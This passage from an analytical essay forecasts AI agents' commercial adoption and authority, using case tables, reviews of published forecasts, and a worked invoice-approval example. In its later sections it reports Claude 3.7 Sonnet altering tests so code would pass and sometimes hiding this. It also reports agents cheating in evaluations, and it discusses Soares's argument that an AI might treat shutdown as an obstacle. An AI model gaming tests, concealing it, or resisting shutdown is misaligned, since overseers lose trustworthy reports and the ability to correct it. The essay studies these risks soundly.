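| General Magic's agents | Low: the agents had few places to go | Unknown | The service attracted few customers | Poor: customers never had a useful agent to judge |
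| Level 3 private cars | Low: owners supervise without pay | Partly on the car maker | Few people bought them | Good |
| Waymo's taxis | High: drivers' wages | Low on average, but one fault can affect the whole fleet | Waymo removed the driver | Partial: the condition doesn't explain years of investment before there were fares |
| OpenAI Five | None: there was no buyer | None outside the game | The agent played without approval | Poor: researchers built it for reasons other than sales |
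| Google's data-centre cooling | High: frequent work for operators | Low: enforced limits and quick corrections | Google removed the approval step | Good |
| Klarna's customer service | High: wages | Higher than the company expected | Klarna relied on AI, then recruited some people again | Partial: the company misjudged the quality of the service |
| Claude Code | High on long tasks | Usually low: programmers can undo most edits | Heavy users chose full automatic approval in over 40% of sessions | Partial: the same users kept some manual approval in most sessions |

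## Using commercial incentives to forecast agency

Explaining why a firm delegated a decision to AI is easier than predicting whether it will delegate one in the future, because nobody yet knows how often the AI will be wrong. People have been forecasting the rise of agents since at least 2012, and we can now compare some of their forecasts with events. The comparison is difficult because the forecasts were often about different things.

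### Four questions that forecasts mix up

A forecast about agents may answer any of four questions:

1. Can developers build an AI that completes a given task by acting on its own?
2. Will anyone pay for it?
3. How much authority will users give it?
4. Will it pursue broad goals of its own, beyond the task?

Whether people buy an AI system, whether it acts without approval, and whether it has aims beyond its task are separate questions. OpenAI Five played whole games in 2019 without anyone approving its moves, but nobody bought it. Many Claude Code customers pay for an agent and still approve some of its commands. An agent that works all night without supervision may have no aim beyond finishing one program.

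Commercial incentives are most useful for forecasting which AI systems will sell and how much authority they will be given, because buyers decide both and bear at least some of the consequences. Incentives are less useful for forecasting what developers can build. For example, investors spent billions on driverless cars for a decade without being able to determine when the cars would work.

Incentives are a particularly poor guide to an AI's goals, since no customer orders an AI with aims of its own. If such aims appear, they will probably be a side effect of how developers made the product. Carlsmith (2021) offers a comparison in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Suppose people pay a lot for tables, and the cheapest way to make tables is from flammable wood. Carlsmith would call this an incentive to make flammable tables, even if buyers would prefer fire-resistant ones. Table sales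 help predict how many tables will be made, but not whether they will be flammable.

### Forecasts of sales

In the current version of the essay, Gwern expects agents to "systematically be preferred over Tool AIs unless they're considerably worse." This forecast would be wrong if customers kept buying advice when equally good agents were available at a similar price. In programming, at least, customers began paying for agents soon after they became useful, so Gwern was right about the direction. But the essay gives no date, and the exception for "considerably worse" agents covers most office agents until about 2025. An investor who acted on the essay in 2016 might have waited nine years for much revenue, longer than the seven years General Magic lasted after going public.

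Companies that sell agents did give a date, 2025. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Sam Altman's forecast, from January of that year, that agents "may" begin working alongside companies' employees before the year was out and make a real difference to how much those companies produced. The word "may" makes this forecast almost impossible to refute, but other executives simply called 2025 "the year of agents." Holmes (2025) reports in *A Reality Check on Agents* that truly autonomous agents had still not arrived late that year, and that technology leaders were telling companies to expect less.

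Sellers called 2025 "the year of agents," but McKinsey's survey that year found most businesses still cautious about them. Coding agents then sold very well in 2026, so the sellers were perhaps a year early about programming. Anyone who concluded from 2025 that customers didn't want agents made a bigger mistake.

In June 2025, Gartner forecast that organisations would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027, which is still a year away. Even then, the result may be disputed, because nobody keeps a full list of projects and firms can abandon one without announcing it.

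We would also learn little about total demand from a correct Gartner forecast. Suppose ten firms each spend $100,000 on an agent project. Five cancel, and the other five are pleased enough to raise their spending to $400,000 each. Half of the projects have been canceled, but total spending has doubled from $1 million to $2 million.

### Forecasts of authority

Karnofsky wrote in 2012 that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work." General-purpose AI that normally acted without approval would count against this view. He looked right for the first few years of general language models, because ChatGPT answered questions and GitHub's Copilot suggested code for a programmer to accept. The default is less clear now. In early 2026, people using Claude's chat website still collaborated with it about as often as they handed it whole tasks, but heavy users of Claude Code often turned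 off the requirement to approve its actions.

Karnofsky's evidence was that nearly all existing software could run as a tool and usually did. But most of that software could not have done a whole job by itself, so people who used it as a tool had not chosen advice over action. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* replied that "Tools won't remain mere tools for long," citing the speed of trading algorithms and autopilots, among other examples. Karnofsky's less famous prediction, that people would skip particular steps of human review once experience justified it, was more accurate. That is roughly what happened with Google's cooling system and Claude Code.

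In the more recent essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that people will stay in control of advanced AI mainly because of market forces, since "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." They think that in most situations, people who have to approve every action will either approve them without real scrutiny or lose business to a less safe competitor, so they aren't predicting that buyers will insist on tools. They expect firms to rely instead on audits, monitoring, reversible actions and automatic cut-offs, and more and more jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and checking that it does it.

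Google's safeguards for its cooling system fit this forecast well, as does the tendency of experienced Claude Code users to approve less and interrupt more. The forecast would fail if many firms gave agents wide authority with little oversight and still prospered. Narayanan and Kapoor's account suggests this is most likely where harms are hard to trace to a company. They argue that Waymo did better than Cruise and Uber partly because it was safer, and because people could easily trace a crash to the company responsible. They accept that market forces arguably failed with social media, whose harms are much harder to trace. Their forecast is therefore strongest where the firm bears most of the loss from an error, which is also where the delegation condition favours review.

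The prediction about the speed of change is harder to test. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* predicts slow effects even if AI's abilities advance rapidly, because firms have to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation. No new model can refute that by itself. The guide calls its thesis almost tautological to those who share it, and adds that if the thesis is wrong, it is likely to be wrong "wholesale."

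They made one dated forecast, that the world in 2027 would look "pretty much like the world in 2025." This is vague, but the 2025 essay also named the rate of adoption as a key measure to track and found no examples of rapid adoption in consequential tasks. The growth since then in companies' spending on AI for coding is a strong candidate. It counts if writing business software is "consequential," which the forecast doesn't make clear.

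In May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues examined Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92, writing in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter named after the essay. Google said the agents had worked from a single prompt, but then disclosed that this prompt "ended up being many thousands of lines" long. It didn't define what counted as human help or release the code or logs. The reviewers still accepted the experiment as part of the "mounting evidence" that agents can do certain kinds of work for very long periods with little or no help. Accepting this evidence changes their view of what developers can build, but it doesn't commit them to a different view of how much authority firms will grant agents.

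### Forecasts of agents with broad goals

Drexler argued in 2019 that "AGI agents offer no compelling value" beyond what a collection of AI services could provide. If customers paid extra for one general agent with open-ended goals when separate services could do the same work, that would be evidence against his claim. So far, customers have mostly bought help with bounded tasks, such as fixing a program or booking a trip, even when the seller calls the product a personal agent.

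Drexler was largely right about what customers would buy but partly wrong about how developers would supply it. After GPT-4 appeared, he reviewed the report and judged that its general picture still fitted well. But he admitted that he had imagined specialised systems, whereas a single language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He also thought that language models might make general agents easier to build than he had expected, and that somebody would probably build them even though services had made them less valuable.

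Carlsmith considered AI systems that outperform the best people at some powerful task, such as scientific research or business strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. He estimated an 80% chance of strong incentives to build such systems by 2070 if building them became possible and affordable. He put the chance of it becoming possible and affordable at 65%, so the chance of both was 52%.

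The other 20% mainly covered the possibility that planning and strategic awareness would not be very useful together. Carlsmith was wary of assuming that AI must do a task the way people do. The driverless cars of the time, for example, had little of the broad understanding of the world that driving might seem to require. Companies might also automate a chief executive's planning with several narrow systems. One would propose plans, another would predict the profit, a third would predict whether a panel of people would find the plan legal and ethical, and a fourth would divide the work. Carlsmith points out that these systems could together behave like a planning agent even if none of them was one individually. Drexler's services might do the same, so it is hard to say which forecast such a company would confirm.

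The forecast will be wrong if, by 2070, developers can build these systems but the economy runs almost entirely on other kinds of AI. Sales of coding agents already show that customers will pay a great deal for planning, so 80% now looks cautious. These sales are much weaker evidence about strategic awareness, because a programmer who buys a coding agent doesn't need it to understand power. Carlsmith warned that his premises were not precise enough for a prediction market, and the difference in evidence for planning and strategic awareness illustrates why.

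In 2022 the AI researcher Katja Grace questioned whether these incentives would be strong enough to matter. She argued that economic pressure might favour systems that resemble agents in limited ways without pushing them to pursue a single goal single-mindedly. Most products in 2026 stop when the task is finished, which fits her argument. But her argument is about how the systems make decisions, and customers might buy the same products whether or not she is right about that.

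### Goals that nobody ordered

Nate Soares gives the main argument for expecting such goals in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He defines "wanting" only by visible behaviour, so an AI wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Long tasks in the real world keep producing obstacles, and an AI that changed direction at each one would rarely finish. Developers who train AI to complete long tasks therefore favour systems that keep pursuing a target and work around obstacles.

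Soares adds, while admitting that he argues for this point even less, that the AI's target may not be the one its developers intended. Evolution favoured humans who left many descendants, but those humans wanted good food and admiring friends, and later invented birth control. An AI that had learned to overcome obstacles in pursuit of the wrong target might treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

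Commercial demand matters to this argument because customers pay for long tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares write in the supplement that laboratories are making AI more agentic because users want it and investors are excited about it. They add that AI tends to become more driven as training makes it more effective. One of their examples is Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which altered tests so that its programs would pass and sometimes hid this from the user, although neither Anthropic nor its customers had asked it to.

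Narayanan and Kapoor's point about errors suggests the reply that buyers reward AI they can control. A company gains nothing from an agent that ignores instructions to stop, and would change suppliers if it had one. An agent can also be persistent within a task and have no aim after it ends. A later review on the same page as Soares's essay adds that an AI might want to act with integrity as well as finish its work, and that integrity could take priority when the two conflict. Some of an agent's persistence comes from the harness, which keeps prompting the model to continue.

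Agents can now complete about a week of human work in METR's tests, so some of what Soares predicted should already be visible. Cheating is the closest match, since an agent that rewrites a test has gotten around an obstacle that its user wanted it to respect. But cheating on an assigned task falls far short of pursuing a goal that outlasts the task. In Gray Swan's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least although it was one of the most capable models, so a more capable agent doesn't necessarily cheat more. The evidence supports the claim that training for results can produce unwanted methods more strongly than the claim that it produces lasting goals.

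But buyers can only reward the control they can observe. If an agent completes 1,000 test runs without a serious fault, a buyer can be about 95% confident that the fault occurs in fewer than 0.3% of similar runs. An agent that does 100,000 tasks a year could still commit up to 300 such faults. Buyers learn even less from the test runs about a fault that appears only in unusual circumstances, such as when someone tries to switch the agent off. Market pressure will therefore remove common and visible misbehaviour much more reliably than rare or hidden misbehaviour.

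### A forecast for paying invoices

Forecasts of an AI's authority are more useful when they concern a particular task. For example, a company might receive 5,000 supplier invoices a month and use an AI to check each one against the order and propose a payment, which a clerk then approves. The following figures are invented, but a company could replace them with its own.

The clerk needs three minutes per invoice and costs $30 an hour, so a review costs $1.50. Late payment loses the company another 10 cents per invoice in discounts, so dropping approval saves $1.60. The AI makes mistakes on 2% of invoices by itself and on 0.5% with a clerk's review, so the error gap is 1.5 percentage points. The company bears the whole loss from a mistake, and no law requires a review.

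Four-fifths of the invoices are small, and a mistake on one of them costs $100 on average. On the large invoices a mistake costs $1,600. The break-even error gap is the saving divided by the loss from a mistake. If the error gap halves every six months, the company reaches break-even at these times:

| | Loss per mistake | Extra loss from dropping review | Break-even error gap | Time to break-even |
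|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small invoices | $100 | $1.50 | 1.6% | Already reached |
| Large invoices | $1,600 | $24 | 0.1% | 23 months |
| Average of all invoices | $400 | $6 | 0.4% | 11 months |

A forecaster who used the average would wrongly expect the company to delegate everything in about 11 months. The company could sensibly delegate the small invoices now, and should keep reviewing the large ones for nearly two years.

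The rate of improvement is the least certain assumption. If METR's curve has the simple form used earlier, with *b* equal to 1, the failure rate on short tasks falls by about half each time the horizon doubles. A doubling time of 3.6 months would then bring the large invoices to break-even in 14 months instead of 23. But METR's tasks mostly involve software, and a company needs its agent to be dependable as well as right on average. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and others that proposes measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. Removing the clerk might also attract fraud, since criminals could send false invoices just small enough to avoid review.

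The company will probably give permission some time after the AI becomes good enough. Google took about two years to move from a cooling system that gave advice to one that acted, although it spent part of that time building the second system. Some programmers were using Claude Code's automatic approval within months. A delay of six months to two years therefore seems reasonable for the small invoices.

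The delay may be longer for large invoices, because rare mistakes take longer to count. At the break-even gap of 0.1%, a clerk checking 1,000 large invoices a month would prevent only one mistake a month. The company would need about a year of records to tell that rate from one twice as high. As the AI improves, permission therefore lags further behind capability, at least where mistakes are expensive.

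Counting from December 2026, these estimates imply that the company will delegate small invoices between mid-2027 and the end of 2028, and large ones in late 2029 or 2030. One could therefore forecast that at the end of 2028 it will pay most small invoices without approval, while a clerk still approves most large ones. If clerks are still approving most small invoices by then, the delay or the cost of mistakes was greater than estimated. If nobody is reviewing the large ones, either the AI improved faster than expected or the company is taking a risk it has not measured.

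Delegating the small invoices would cut clerks' review time from 250 hours a month to 50. Clerks also chase missing orders and settle disputes with suppliers, so this would not eliminate four-fifths of their jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about truck drivers, who also inspect their vehicles, look after the freight and handle paperwork. A forecast for an occupation needs a separate estimate for each of its main tasks.

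### What would change the forecast

Several kinds of evidence would justify moving these dates before the company itself changes anything.

| Indicator | Suggests earlier delegation | Suggests later delegation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rates | Clerks rarely correct the AI but still catch planted mistakes | Clerks often make corrections that prove right | Clerks may have stopped reading |
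| Pricing by outcome | Suppliers charge only for invoices paid correctly | Suppliers return to charging for use | The supplier may decide what counts as correct |
| Insurance terms | Insurers cover payments that nobody approved, at a low premium | Insurers exclude such payments | Insurers may have few past claims to go on |
| Suppliers' warranties | Suppliers refund the full loss from a mistake | Refunds cannot exceed the monthly fee | Investors' money may be subsidising the refunds |
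| Restored approval steps | Similar companies drop review and leave it off | Similar companies bring it back after losses | A regulator may have required the change |

Warranties and insurance are especially informative because they put a price on the AI's mistakes. Suppose a supplier charges 80 cents per large invoice to cover all losses from the AI's mistakes. If the average loss is $1,600, the supplier loses money when the AI is wrong on more than one invoice in 2,000. The supplier may have records from hundreds of customers, so a customer could learn more about the error rate from the supplier's price than from a year of its own records.

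The warranty would also directly change the company's decision. The company would pay 80 cents to avoid $1.60 in review and delay, and the supplier would bear the losses, so the company could stop reviewing large invoices immediately, without waiting to measure the error rate. American Express's promise to cover mistaken purchases by registered agents could have a similar effect on cardholders.

Approval steps that companies restore are stronger evidence for a forecast than those they never removed, because the companies have tried working both ways. When Klarna resumed hiring people for customer service, that was a modest reason to expect slower delegation in that field, since AI kept most of the work. If several large customers of coding agents went back to approving every command after costly failures, that would be a much stronger reason to lower a forecast.

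None of these indicators would detect an AI with broad goals of its own, because such an AI might pay every invoice correctly for years. Forecasting such goals would require testing what an agent does when its user cancels the task, or when it can obtain access that the task doesn't require. Customers have little reason to pay for these tests unless they expect to bear the loss if the agent misbehaves.
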